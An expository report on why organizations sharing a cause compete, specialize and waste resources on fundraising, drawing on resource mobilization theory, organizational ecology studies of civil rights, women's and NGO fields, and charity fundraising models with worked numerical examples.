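# Competition, infighting and credit-claiming among organizations that share a cause

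## Why organizations with the same goal compete

Most social movements consist of several organizations. The American civil rights movement of the 1960s had at least four national ones: the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). All four wanted justice for Black Americans, but they also needed money, volunteers, news coverage and attention from officials, and they often sought these from the same people. The peace, women's and environmental movements had similar rivalries, and so do the groups that now campaign about the risks of artificial intelligence. Sociologists began to study this rivalry systematically in the 1970s, using ideas borrowed from the economics of firms.

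Organizations that share a cause compete for the few people willing to support it. A movement usually seeks a collective good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to obtain it. If one organization wins a fair-housing law, its rival's members live under the same law, so a leader who cared only about the goal would welcome the rival's success. But because people will get the law anyway, few of them contribute unprompted, and each organization has to find and keep the minority who will. Rivals look for that minority in the same places. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, cite a study of a 1961 demonstration that the Baltimore chapter of CORE sponsored. Many of the participants were also active in the NAACP, the SCLC or other political groups.

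Zald and McCarthy took up the consequences in *Social Movement Industries* (1979), a working paper that became a book chapter in 1980. They wrote that organizations with similar goals are in basic competition for what their shared supporters can give, even though such organizations "ought" to cooperate (the quotation marks are theirs).

### The basic terms

In this vocabulary, a *social movement* is a set of opinions in a population that favor changing some part of society. A *movement organization* is a formal organization that identifies its goals with those of a social movement and tries to achieve them. A *movement industry* consists of all the movement organizations with broadly similar goals, much as an industry in economics consists of firms that sell similar products. The analyst decides where one movement industry stops and the next begins, and therefore which groups count as rivals.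 A group that campaigns for legal abortion could belong to an abortion-law industry, to the women's movement or to a population-control movement. McCarthy and Zald point out that economists have the same trouble deciding whether to study chairs or furniture.

An *adherent* is a person or institution that agrees with the goal but may give nothing to it. A *constituent* gives an organization money, time or other support. Much of a movement organization's daily work is turning adherents into constituents and keeping them. Constituents need not benefit from the movement's success themselves. The standard example is Northern white liberals who supported the Southern civil rights movement. McCarthy and Zald expect such people to control more money than the intended beneficiaries and to spread it over more causes. Fundraisers therefore have good reason to seek their support, even though they can't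 count on it.

Organizations also differ in what they ask of members. An *inclusive organization* asks little of most members, sometimes only a mailed check, and lets them belong to other groups. An *exclusive organization* demands heavy commitment and discourages membership elsewhere. At the extreme, its recruits go through a long trial period and submit to the group's doctrine and leaders. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer 2019), a review of research on quarrels within movements, traces the distinction to a 1966 article by Zald and Roberta Ash.

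McCarthy and Zald assume that a movement organization behaves as though its own survival were its primary goal, because it can pursue other goals only if it survives. Two groups that want the same law may therefore still compete for the same donation.

### Competition, differentiation and conflict

In everyday use, "rivalry" covers three different things. *Competition* means that two organizations seek the same scarce resource. Two groups that mail appeals to the same household in the same week compete for a donation, even if neither knows of the other. *Differentiation* means offering supporters something the rival does not, such as a lawsuit instead of a march, or a more modest goal. *Conflict* means acting against the rival itself, for example by denying its right to speak for the cause or by trying to take its name, members or official standing.

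Organizations can respond to competition without conflict, by adding issues to their agendas or by specializing. During the early and mid-1960s, both the NAACP and SNCC paid more attention to antipoverty policy. Drawing on both groups' archives, the political scientist Catherine Paden names competition among civil rights organizations as a cause. The founders of the National Welfare Rights Organization instead presented it as a group for Black welfare recipients, apparently in part because older civil rights organizations already had understandings about who covered what. *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, a later statistical study of the peace, women's and environmental movements, also links competition to narrower tactics and goals.

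Zald and McCarthy do not always separate competition from conflict. They predict, for instance, that scarcity increases "direct competition and conflict" together. Scarcity increases competition almost by definition, but whether it leads one organization to attack another is an empirical question, and the more interesting one. Ghaziani and Kretschmer find that the research as a whole often fails to separate quarrels within an organization from quarrels between organizations. They also use "infighting" much more broadly than this report uses "conflict", since they include any dissent among activists about the movement's direction, even if it damages no relationships.

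### When competition turns into conflict

Zald and McCarthy predict that conflict between similar organizations will increase as spare resources decline. People donate to causes from what they have left after more pressing expenses, so total donations depend on the business cycle, as well as on the number of sympathizers and how well organizations reach them. While the total is growing, a group can expand by finding new donors, but when it shrinks, to hold its income steady a group has to keep donors whom a rival also needs.

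One example is a dispute between the NAACP and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a litigation group. The Fund had separated from the NAACP in 1957, under pressure from the tax authorities, so that gifts to it would stay tax-deductible. Few people noticed the separation, and for 22 years donors sent money to one organization that they meant for the other. In 1979, as funding for civil rights groups declined, the NAACP decided to try to bar the Fund from using the NAACP initials in fundraising appeals.

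Zald and McCarthy use the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to illustrate the opposite condition, in which the supply of donations is growing. In the early 1970s the ACLU expanded from free-speech litigation into opposition to the Vietnam War and the Nixon administration, and into women's rights and abortion. It recruited tens of thousands of members by mail while working on issues that antiwar groups and the National Organization for Women already covered. Little open conflict followed, which Zald and McCarthy attribute to the growth in donations at the time.

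Two examples are too few to test a hypothesis, and the NAACP dispute had an unusual cause, the shared name. But the confusion over the name had lasted two decades, so it alone does not explain why the quarrel became so strident when it did. The timing gives the scarcity argument some support.

The prediction about membership starts from the cost of making a member. An exclusive organization invests heavily in instructing and testing its recruits, and it gets nothing from a recruit who leaves for a rival. Zald and McCarthy therefore expect conflict to grow as exclusive organizations compete for a limited pool of potential members. They use this to explain why small, sect-like groups fight so bitterly over differences that outsiders can barely see. Their extreme case is the murderous conflict in the 1960s between the Nation of Islam and the Organization of Afro-American Unity, which Malcolm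 X founded after leaving the Nation and which took several of its members with it. (They treat conflict after a split as a topic of its own.)

Exclusivity can also come from the law. American labor law gives one union the right to bargain for a group of workers, and the losing union has to leave. The United Farm Workers and the Teamsters fought on these terms to represent California farm workers, and the two national teachers' organizations fought more mildly over school districts and colleges. Because the rules allowed only one winner, we can explain these fights without assuming that the members were zealots.

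### Two groups and 1,000 adherents

Rivalry between inclusive organizations should be milder, as an invented example shows. Two organizations, A and B, appeal to the same 1,000 adherents. Each persuades 300 of them, and a person's response to A is independent of their response to B. Then 90 people find both appeals persuasive, 210 like only A, 210 like only B, and 490 like neither.

If both organizations are inclusive, the 90 join both. Each organization then has 300 members, and 510 people have joined at least one. If B improves its appeal and persuades 400 people, A still has 300 members, because nobody had to leave A to join B.

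If both organizations are exclusive, the 90 have to choose one. Suppose they divide evenly, so that each group has 255 members. When B's appeal improves in the same way, 120 people find both persuasive. If they also divide evenly, A has 240 members, 15 fewer than before, even though it has done nothing differently.

| | Members of A | Members of B | People in at least one group |
|---|---|---|---|
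| Overlap allowed, equal appeal | 300 | 300 | 510 |
| Overlap allowed, B persuades 400 | 300 | 400 | 580 |
| Exclusive, equal appeal | 255 | 255 | 510 |
| Exclusive, B persuades 400 | 240 | 340 | 580 |

Even the exclusive case is not fully zero-sum, since 70 of B's 85 new members belonged to neither group before. As the pool fills up, more of B's gain comes from A. If each appeal persuades 800 of the 1,000, the exclusive groups have 480 members each. If B then persuades 900, it rises to 540 while A falls to 440, so two thirds of B's gain comes from A. The membership prediction therefore depends heavily on the pool being limited. Two exclusive groups may leave each other alone for years if the population is full of people neither has approached.

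Zald and McCarthy base their own argument on the fact that no inclusive organization has the full loyalty of most of its supporters. About 30 percent of the members of Common Cause, a lobby for political reform, also belonged to the League of Women Voters. Organizations rent and lend one another their mailing lists, so a first gift to one group tends to bring requests from others. Leaders who survey their members know about the overlap, and this gives them a reason not to attack a rival that many of those members also support. Exclusive organizations mostly forbid dual membership, and when they permit it, the purpose may be to infiltrate the other group.

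A person can belong to several organizations but can give each dollar to only one. Suppose that every member in the example gives $100 to each group they have joined, so that two inclusive groups of 300 members raise $30,000 each. In a recession, the 90 people who belong to both decide they can afford only one gift. Their contributions fall from $18,000 to $9,000, and each group can now gain a share of that $9,000 only if the other loses it. The rivalry for this part of the income has become zero-sum, even though the members are no more exclusive in their loyalties than before. Open membership protects inclusive groups from conflict as long as supporters can afford to give to both, so the predictions about membership and scarcity have to be considered together.

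### Ideological distance and official recognition

Zald and McCarthy expect rancor between organizations that address similar audiences to increase as the organizations disagree more about how much change is necessary and which tactics to use. They explain this mainly by the role of the authorities, rather than by dislike between people with different convictions.

Officials who face a movement usually prefer to deal with the organizations that ask for less. They invite those organizations' leaders to meetings and treat them as the movement's legitimate representatives. Organizations with more sweeping demands are left out and lose government recognition, a resource that is hard to replace. Their leaders then openly attack the recognized groups, and the movement's many terms for degrees of selling out come from such attacks. If the recognized groups counterattack, they may raise their standing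 further with officials and onlookers, but they deepen the quarrel. Under other conditions, they gain just as much by staying silent. The long struggle between communist and non-communist unions in the United States in the 1940s and 1950s is an example of attack and counterattack. Grants from institutions should cause similar conflict when other groups know about them.

If this account is right, moderate and radical groups should coexist more peacefully when officials ignore all of them, or admit all of them, than when officials admit only some. Zald and McCarthy do not test this prediction, but someone could.

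The prediction about distance can be reconciled with what they say about sects, where the combatants are nearly identical, if similarity and distance have separate effects. The same assumption reconciles it with a point that McCarthy and Zald take from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, that organizations compete for resources with those whose offerings are most like their own. Similarity makes two groups likely to want the same supporters. When they do, distance in goals and tactics gives them something to attack each other about and gives officials a reason to prefer one of them. On this reading, the worst conflicts are between groups close enough to appeal to the same person and far enough apart for that person's choice to seem important. Neither paper offers a way to measure how far apart that is, which makes it too easy to explain any feud after the event.

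### Money or conviction

In their closing pages, Zald and McCarthy concede that the comparison with firms is incomplete, because movement organizations often compete for what the two call symbolic dominance. Each organization wants to define the terms on which the whole movement acts, and to persuade sympathizers that it has the best program, tactics and leaders. Zald and McCarthy write that the study of movements will eventually have to join with the study of culture and language. In the example above, A and B could share 90 members, but they cannot both be the organization that decides what the cause stands for. Two inclusive groups may therefore still compete even when both have healthy budgets.

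Critics of the resource theory go further and argue that activists often quarrel because they sincerely disagree. The theory has trouble answering them because McCarthy and Zald deliberately assume that any society contains enough discontent to supply a movement, provided that someone organizes it effectively and with the resources of an established group. They cite the older Americans who lobbied for Medicare, the public health insurance program. A group set up by the labor federation AFL-CIO organized them only after the bill was before Congress. *Social Movements*, a later handbook chapter by McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, describes the approach as treating discontent as constant and resources as variable. That simplification is reasonable for explaining why movements grow when they do, but not for deciding whether beliefs cause feuds, since a researcher who holds beliefs constant cannot find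 that they made a difference. McCarthy and Zald also relied heavily on American organizations of the left. In the course notes *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver judges some of their 1977 hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful.

From the 1990s, many researchers looked to identity, ideology and culture to explain infighting. Ghaziani and Kretschmer describe lesbian and gay organizers who fought at length over whether the title of a march on Washington should name bisexual and transgender people. The organizers were deciding whom their movement was for, but the title also affected fundraising, the list of demands and the choice of speakers. Most quarrels probably have mixed causes like these, so a single case history rarely settles which cause mattered more.

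Comparing pairs of organizations is a better way to tell whether resources or convictions drive feuds. Suppose one pair disagrees deeply but draws on separate supporters, while another agrees on nearly everything and depends on the same donors. The second pair should fight more if resources drive feuds, and the first if convictions do. *Fighting for Not-So-Religious Souls* (2019) applies similar reasoning to violence by Marxist guerrillas in Colombia, where non-Catholic churches preached a doctrine at odds with the guerrillas' ideology and also competed with them for followers. The intensity of religious competition in a municipality affected the violence, which a clash of ideas alone would not explain. The guerrillas also reacted more violently in municipalities with coca crops, where they had income to protect. The result favors competition as a cause, but guerrillas and churches do not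 share a goal, so it may not apply to groups that do.

Evidence from rebels who fight the same government gives more support to the explanation based on convictions. Gade, Hafez and Gabbay (2019), in *Fratricide in Rebel Movements*, examined which Syrian militant groups fought one another. Ideologically distant pairs were more likely to fight than close ones, and pairs of unequal size were more likely to fight than pairs of equal size. Sharing a state sponsor did not reduce the fighting. That result is ambiguous for the resource theory, because a common source of money could leave groups with less to fight about or lead them to fight over the sponsor's favor. Zald and McCarthy expect dependence on a few funders to have both effects. The finding about size fits a struggle for power at least as well as a clash of beliefs. Killing a rival's fighters is also very different from criticizing a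 rival in the newspapers, so the Syrian results are only weak evidence about advocacy groups in a democracy.

Timing can also help distinguish feuds over resources from feuds over convictions. A feud over resources should intensify when income falls and ease when it recovers, even if neither side changes its program. A feud over convictions should begin when the movement faces a question on which the two sides disagree, such as whether to accept a compromise bill, and more money should not end it. What leaders give up is also evidence of their motives. In the late 1970s the ACLU defended the right of Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, and membership renewals dropped drastically, especially since many recent members had joined for other causes. An organization that put survival above all else would have had good reason to stay out of Skokie. The case was not a feud with a rival, but it shows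 that an organization will sometimes accept losing members to defend a principle.

Competition can change what organizations believe, or at least what they profess, and this complicates all these tests. Ghaziani and Kretschmer report from earlier research that leaders who need stable funding in a crowded field reconsider their strategy, and that some groups move from radical to moderate positions, or the reverse, as a result. The competition may therefore have produced a wide ideological gap between feuding groups. To treat the gap as a cause, a researcher would have to record both groups' positions before they began to compete for the same supporters.

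Convictions can also determine who counts as a competitor. In *Fratricidal Rebels*, a study of Algeria's civil war, Hafez (2020) argues that a group's most threatening challengers come from its own ideological family, because they endanger its cohesion and can push it to the margins of the movement. Extremist groups tend to kill such rivals. Groups nearer the center use other means, such as forming a counterweight, defecting or outbidding, which means winning supporters with more extreme demands or tactics than the rival's. Hafez presents Algeria as a first check on the argument, not a full test. If the argument holds more widely, it would be hard even in principle to measure how much of a feud is about money and how much is about belief, since the two groups compete for the same followers because they share beliefs.

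## Specialization among rival organizations

Rivals that share beliefs can avoid conflict by differentiating themselves. Zald and McCarthy consider this the main form of competition among inclusive organizations in modern America. Such organizations differ slightly in their goals and more clearly in their tactics, so a committed supporter has a reason to join several. Exclusive organizations gain less from differentiation because they reshape people's beliefs after recruiting them. Their growth therefore depends more on how well they recruit than on what people wanted beforehand.

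### How crowding creates specialists

Each organization that adopts a popular tactic makes it less rewarding for the next. Suppose a cause has 1,000 potential supporters, and each gives to only one organization, chosen from those that use the tactic they prefer. Six hundred prefer lobbying, 240 prefer lawsuits and 160 prefer marches. Organizations that use the same tactic share its supporters equally, and each founder picks the tactic that will attract the most supporters. The table shows how many supporters each founder could expect.

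| Founder | From lobbying | From lawsuits | From marches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 240 | 160 | Lobbying |
| Second | 300 | 240 | 160 | Lobbying |
| Third | 200 | 240 | 160 | Lawsuits |
| Fourth | 200 | 120 | 160 | Lobbying |
| Fifth | 150 | 120 | 160 | Marches |

Nobody organizes marches until the fifth founder arrives, although 160 people wanted them from the start. The fifth founder may have no particular fondness for marching. The same arithmetic applies to issues, such as forests or air pollution, and to kinds of supporters, such as students or retirees. An existing organization can also specialize, by dropping the activities in which its rivals are stronger. (Outbidding is another way to stand out.)

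The example assumes that people want different things. Zald and McCarthy expect the range of organizations in a movement to depend partly on how varied its potential supporters already are. If all 1,000 people wanted lobbying, the fifth founder could not attract supporters by offering something else, and five nearly identical groups would have 200 supporters each.

### Resource partitioning

Organizations can specialize because their field is crowded, but also because a few large organizations dominate it. The theory of *resource partitioning* describes the second route. It comes from organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies populations of organizations much as biologists study populations of animals. The standard example is American beer. A few large brewers came to dominate the market with products meant to appeal to as many drinkers as possible. Drinkers who wanted something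 else had few choices, so small breweries could survive by serving them.

A generalist that wants the center of a market has to appeal to the average customer, and large generalists do this more cheaply than medium-sized ones. When the medium-sized firms fail, customers at the edges of the market lose the generalists that made some effort to serve them, and specialists can move in. The large firms have little reason to compete for these customers, because there are few of them and a product designed for them might put off the average customer. Microbrewers also cultivated an artisanal identity, in opposition to "industrial" beer, that industrial brewers could not easily copy.

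The two explanations rely on different features of a field: the number of organizations and how concentrated the field is. A field of ten equal organizations has as many members as a field of one giant and nine small rivals, but only the second is concentrated. Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 0.10 for ten equal organizations and about 0.33 if one organization has 55 percent of the market and nine others have 5 percent each.

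### Specialization and survival

The sociologists Sarah Soule and Brayden King tested both explanations in *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*. They used a database of protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1986 to study the peace, women's and environmental organizations active in New York State. Earlier researchers had mostly found organizations in directories, but Soule and King counted any group that took part in a protest. They coded how narrow each group's tactics and goals were, and used the same records to measure how active it was relative to others in its industry. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index.

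Organizations had narrower tactics and goals where competition was stronger, as McCarthy and Zald's theory predicts. Less established organizations were also more specialized in more concentrated industries, which fits the idea of small groups settling around large ones, but established organizations did not show this pattern. The survival results fit the theory less well. Organizations that specialized in either tactics or goals were more likely to shut down than generalists, except in highly concentrated industries.

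Differentiation seems to have been a risky response to pressure for most of these protest organizations, although people often assume it helps groups because a firm with its own market segment has less competition and steadier customers. The invented example suggests why it was risky. The marching group has the fewest supporters, and if a quarter of them lose their enthusiasm for marches, it has 120 left and no other activity to fall back on. Any of the three lobbying groups could also start organizing marches and compete with it. A single group with all 600 lobbying supporters would be less tempted to do so.

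The result has other possible explanations. Competition may have forced mainly weak organizations to specialize, and these were already likely to fail. Or specialization may have been risky but still better than remaining a weak generalist in a crowded center. Comparing specialists with generalists can't show how the same group would have done if it had chosen differently.

The newspaper data may also exaggerate the danger. According to research reviewed in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* (Olzak and Ryo, 2007), national newspapers are more likely to report a protest if it is large, nearby or dramatic. A small specialist, or a group that gave up protest for lobbying, could therefore disappear from the news while it was still active. But it is hard to see why this would happen less in concentrated industries, so the exception that resource partitioning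 predicts is still evidence for that theory.

### Density dependence

Crowding also affects whether people start new organizations. Organizational ecologists' theory of *density dependence* holds that the number of organizations in a population, called its *density*, has two opposite effects on foundings. When few organizations of a kind exist, each new one makes that kind more familiar, until donors, officials and recruits regard it as the natural way to pursue such a goal, which sociologists call *legitimacy*. As density grows, each addition adds less legitimacy and intensifies competition for money and members more. The founding rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern researchers have found among trade unions, newspapers and breweries.

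A standard formula for this pattern is:

founding rate = c × exp(aN − bN²)

N is the number of existing organizations, c is the rate when there are none, and a and b are positive numbers that the researcher estimates from data. The term aN represents how much existing organizations encourage founders, and bN² represents competition, which grows faster. The rate peaks at N = a/(2b), where the slope of the exponent, a − 2bN, is zero.

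If a = 0.02 and b = 0.0001, the founding rate peaks at 0.02/0.0002 = 100 organizations. The exponent is then 2 − 1 = 1, so people found new groups at about 2.7 times the rate with no existing groups. At 50 organizations, and again at 150, the rate is about 2.1 times the starting rate. At 200, it returns to the starting rate. The population can keep growing well past 100, because the formula describes only foundings, and the total rises as long as more groups open than close.

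Researchers who use the formula usually count organizations, estimate a and b, and infer legitimacy and competition from the curve without measuring either. Anything else that first encouraged and then discouraged founders over the same years could produce a similar curve, so these studies also have to control for funding, politics and public opinion.

### African American and women's organizations

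Minkoff (1995), in *Interorganizational Influences on the Founding of African American Organizations, 1955-1985*, applied the theory to 214 national groups listed in a directory of associations and sorted them by strategy. Of these, 156 were advocacy groups, such as the NAACP, which worked through courts, legislatures and other established channels. Half of these advocacy groups also provided services. Another 43 were service groups, such as the National Urban League, which offered help like job training and scholarships. Only 15 were protest groups, such as SNCC, which used disruption.

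As predicted, each new advocacy group encouraged the founding of others until there were about 43, around 1968 or 1969, and discouraged it after that. Advocacy and protest groups also competed, despite their different tactics. In the main model, each additional protest organization lowered the founding rate of advocacy groups by roughly a third. Fewer new service groups formed as the number of advocacy groups grew, although this link disappeared once Minkoff controlled for influences such as philanthropic funding and Black educational attainment. More new advocacy groups formed when there were more service groups, perhaps because the older service associations had made national Black organizations familiar.

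If these estimates are right, using a different tactic only partly protects an organization from competition, because protest and advocacy groups may still need the same members and sponsors. But the estimates rest on 31 yearly observations, and some are fragile. The apparent effect of protest groups on the founding of service groups changed from positive to negative when Minkoff added the controls. The effect of money was steadier, with people founding more advocacy and service groups in years after foundations and corporations gave more.

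Minkoff (1997), in *The Sequencing of Social Movements*, studied 402 national women's organizations over the same three decades. In the basic model, a was 0.039 and b was 0.00014, so the estimated peak in foundings came at about 140 organizations. The women's movement reached that number between 1971 and 1972. By the late 1970s, its dense national field included mass-membership groups such as the National Organization for Women, litigation and research groups, single-issue groups such as the National Abortion Rights Action League, and election campaign funds. This order of events fits the idea that crowding encourages specialization, but the model covers foundings and protests, not how specialized the groups were.

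Minkoff found support but no competition across the two movements. Each additional Black organization raised the founding rate of women's groups by about 2 percent, with no sign of a later reversal, and the growth of women's groups had no detectable effect on the founding of Black ones. Organizers of women's groups could copy a form that donors and officials had already accepted while recruiting members from a different population. Together, the two studies suggest that having separate supporters protects an organization from competition better than having a separate tactic does.

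### The slowdown in international NGOs

The theory also seems to fit a much larger and more recent population, international nongovernmental organizations. These are private nonprofit groups that monitor elections, deliver disaster relief or protect wildlife in more than one country. Bush and Hadden (2019) report in *Density and Decline in the Founding of International NGOs* that the number of these groups worldwide grew by 16 percent in 1995 but by only 1.5 percent in 2012, and that foundings in the United States peaked in 1994. They find the slowdown puzzling because governments and international bodies had come to rely on such groups more, and the problems the groups worked on had not gone away.

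Bush and Hadden used tax records on more than 4,000 American groups founded between 1992 and 2012 and found that founding rates depended on density, even after controlling for domestic politics, the international environment and attention to the issues. They also interviewed founders and long-time staff in conservation and democracy assistance, which gave them evidence of how density affects founding that the counts alone could not provide. Early founders in these fields could expect help from existing organizations, while later ones met discouragement and competition.

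Bush and Hadden's later book, *Crowded Out* (2025), describes international NGOs becoming more specialized, even though the complex problems they address might seem to call for broad organizations. Their article *The End of the Age of NGOs* (2025) describes further troubles for the sector, including lost funding, pressure from governments and the closure of the United States Agency for International Development. The closure cannot explain the slowdown in the sector's growth, which began long before it. Many international NGOs mainly deliver services under contracts or grants, so a movement funded by members' dues might become crowded at a very different size.

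### Benefits to the movement

A movement may benefit from variety among its organizations even if specialized ones fail sooner. Olzak and Ryo studied 292 national Black organizations between 1955 and 1988, which pursued 23 kinds of goals through 51 kinds of activities. They measured diversity as the probability that two organizations picked at random differ in their goals, or in their tactics. Civil rights protests were more numerous in the years after goals became more diverse. More diverse tactics had no clear effect on protest, but were followed by larger federal budgets for the Commission on Civil Rights. Olzak and Ryo suggest that potential participants respond to what organizations stand for, while policymakers respond to the range of pressure they face. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the study has only about 30 yearly observations and measures success by one agency's budget.

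The diversity of goals and tactics increased at first as organizations multiplied. Beyond 108 organizations, additional ones reduced the diversity of tactics, and beyond 127 they also reduced the diversity of goals. This is consistent with Soule and King's finding that organizations were narrower where competition was stronger, because competition can narrow each organization without producing a division of labor among them. If ten groups all do nothing but litigate, for example, each is a specialist, but the field has no tactical diversity.

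### Specialization as a common identity

Activists may not think of specialization as a way to compete. For *Niche Activism* (2007), Levitsky interviewed 31 founders and leaders from 15 gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender organizations in Chicago, including litigators, lobbyists, street protesters, newspapers and support groups for Black, Latina and Asian members. Most described specialization as a practical way to handle a complicated task. They reasoned that legal change would not end prejudice in schools or families, and that no single organization could do everything well. Juanita Crespo of Amigas Latinas, a support group, compared the organizations to parts of a body that have to stay attached.

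Levitsky argues that this division of labor helped produce a common identity. Organizations relied on one another for skills they lacked, and activists came to see even groups they disliked, sometimes strongly, as part of the same effort. Nearly all the activists mentioned infighting, and activists of color said that the largest advocacy groups neglected their concerns. But many of the same people called those groups' legal work essential. Lawyers from Lambda Legal, a national litigation group, had advised members of Amigas Latinas on child custody and sued so that Black gay and lesbian Chicagoans could march in a major African American parade.

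Organizations of the same type cooperated most, although competition theory predicts the most rivalry among them. They had more to compete for, but their similar work also gave them more to discuss. Lawyers at Lambda, the Illinois ACLU and the AIDS Legal Council consulted one another on cases, sometimes brought them jointly, and met colleagues from other groups twice a year to coordinate national strategy.

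The study provides less evidence about why the organizations specialized. Levitsky chose groups well known for a particular approach, which leaves out those that failed to find a niche. Leaders also have good reasons to tell an interviewer that their organization fills a necessary role. But they criticized one another frankly, and Levitsky checked the reported cooperation against newsletters, websites and press accounts. Organizations can specialize under competitive pressure and still come to value the arrangement, so the interviews do not refute the competitive explanation.

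### The risks of breadth

The ACLU's troubles over Skokie show the danger of the opposite strategy. Its expansion in the early 1970s had looked sensible, since Zald and McCarthy note that a firm with such a well-known name would normally improve its position by adding products. But the expansion brought in so many people with other priorities that the ACLU lost members by doing its original work.

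Unlike a shopper, who can buy one of a company's products and ignore the rest, a member pays dues that help fund everything an organization does. Each new issue brings in people who may object to the organization's other work. A specialized organization's supporters agree about its work, but they may all lose interest in it at the same time. If the ACLU had remained a free-speech organization, it might have lost fewer members over Skokie, but it would have had tens of thousands fewer members beforehand.

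### Division of labor or duplication

Two organizations with different names and slogans may do nearly the same work. One can test this by asking what would be lost if one of them closed. In the invented field of five groups, closing one of the three lobbying groups would change little, because the other two would inherit its 200 supporters and could keep lobbying with the same 600 supporters in total. The movement would also save the cost of an office. If the marching group closed, however, the marches would end and 160 people would stop giving.

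A second legal group may take cases that the first has no time for, or serve clients whom the first does not reach, as the AIDS Legal Council did. Zald and McCarthy note that litigation and lobbying groups build up expertise that others would find expensive to duplicate, but rarely have strong ties to ordinary supporters. A law group and a membership group can therefore each supply what the other lacks. Zald and McCarthy expect organizations with different but compatible skills to reach domain agreements more easily than groups with similar tactics.

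Specialization is most useful when one organization's work makes another's more effective. After Lambda won a lawsuit over harassment in schools, a Chicago education group explained its legal consequences to school officials, and Lambda considered this publicity essential to its strategy of bringing test cases. Rick Garcia, who ran the lobbying group Equality Illinois, gave Levitsky another example. Garcia told the protest group Queer Nation that county board members were promising gay activists an antidiscrimination ordinance while telling conservatives something else. Queer Nation's members disrupted a board meeting and threw waffles, while Garcia sat there in a suit and shrugged. By Garcia's account, the board president then called to ask how they could move forward.

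## Fundraising competition and its waste

Organizations that do complementary work may still ask the same people for money. Every appeal costs money, and some of what it raises might otherwise have gone to another group. Economists have studied the resulting waste mainly among charities, where tax returns and donor accounts provide good data.

### Why charities keep asking

A charity gains from an appeal whenever the gifts exceed the cost of asking, even if it takes the money from similar charities. Suppose a charity spends $10 on letters for every reply it gets, and the average reply contains $15, of which the donor would otherwise have given $12 to a second charity with the same cause. The first charity gains $5, but the two charities together have spent $10 to raise an extra $3, so they have $7 less for their work.

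Rose-Ackerman (1982), in *Charitable Giving and "Excessive" Fundraising*, modeled fundraising competition when anyone can found a charity. In the model, people hear of a charity only if it mails them a brochure. Each charity writes first to the people it expects to give the most, so the average gift per brochure falls as the mailing grows. If a brochure costs $2, fundraising takes 20 percent of receipts when the average gift per brochure is $10, and half when it is $4. A charity stops when the next brochure would bring in less than it costs. The surplus from its more generous donors pays for its services.

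That surplus attracts new charities, which write to the same donors and reduce the average gift. People keep founding charities as long as a newcomer can cover its costs, until the last one to enter spends nearly all its receipts on fundraising. If founders can also adopt any ideology they like, the established charities end up spending nearly all their receipts on fundraising too. Economists usually approve of entry that eliminates profits because it benefits customers, but a charity's surplus is the money for its clients, so when entry eliminates it, the fundraising does nothing for them.

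Rose-Ackerman argues that making charities publish their fundraising costs would not prevent this. A charity that had a bad year would report that fundraising took a larger share of its receipts, which would put off more donors and increase the share again. A successful charity could grow by the same process in reverse. New charities would still enter, unless donors assumed that newcomers were especially wasteful.

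Rose-Ackerman does not think real charities are close to this outcome. Donors are loyal to charities they know, and a limited number of people want to found new ones. These obstacles limit the waste, but they also limit the range of causes donors can support.

### A contest for a fixed sum

A simple contest shows how the waste grows with the number of rivals. Donors give a fixed total of 100 to n identical charities, and each charity receives a share equal to its share of all solicitation. If one charity spends s and all of them together spend S, that charity keeps

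100 × s/S − s.

One more unit of spending increases its receipts by 100 × (S − s)/S², so it spends more until this equals 1. Identical charities all spend the same amount, S/n. Substituting that for s gives

S = 100(n − 1)/n.

| Charities | Each spends | Total solicitation | Each keeps | Left for services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

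Every charity would do better if they all spent less. Two charities that spent 1 each would still receive 50 each and keep 49. But either one could then increase its spending to 9, receive 90 and keep 81, while the other kept only 9.

The most important assumption is that total giving never changes, which makes all solicitation wasteful by definition. The model also assumes that charities are equally good at asking, that donors have no loyalties, and that each charity maximizes what it keeps while taking its rivals' spending as given. It also holds the number of charities fixed, and the waste grows if new ones can enter. If each charity has to spend 4 on an office before it can solicit, a fifth charity just covers this cost and a sixth would not. Solicitation then takes 80 of the 100 donated and the five offices take the other 20, leaving nothing for services.

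Real charities spend far less than this. *Do Nonprofits Engage in Excessive Fundraising?* (Gayle, 2024) cites estimates that American charities spend an average of 15 to 18 percent of donations on fundraising. One likely reason is that solicitation creates some new giving as well as shifting donations between charities.

The contest model can also allow for appeals that increase total giving. Let e be the percentage by which total giving rises when everyone's solicitation rises by 1 percent. Charities acting as one would spend a share e of their receipts on fundraising, while n competing charities would spend a share (n − 1 + e)/n. If e is 0.2 and five charities acting together would spend 20 to raise 100, the same five would spend about 120 to raise about 143 if they competed. Donors would give 43 percent more, but the charities would have only 23 left for services instead of 80. Evidence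 that appeals increase total giving therefore does not show that they are worth their cost, because the new giving must also exceed what the charities spent on the appeals.

### New, early and diverted gifts

A donation in response to an appeal may be *new giving*, money the donor would otherwise have spent on something other than charity. It may also be *giving moved in time*, which charities would have received later, or *giving taken from others*, which would have gone to other charities. A charity that counts only the donations from its appeal can't tell these apart.

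Researchers need records of gifts to many charities over many weeks to separate them. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses records of gifts to 80,000 charities by more than 100,000 British donors who give through accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation (CAF). The paper examines six national appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for large aid agencies. In the first five weeks of an appeal, gifts to the committee and its 13 members were nearly five times their usual level. Gifts to all other charities also rose by 10 percent, but then fell below their usual level for several weeks.

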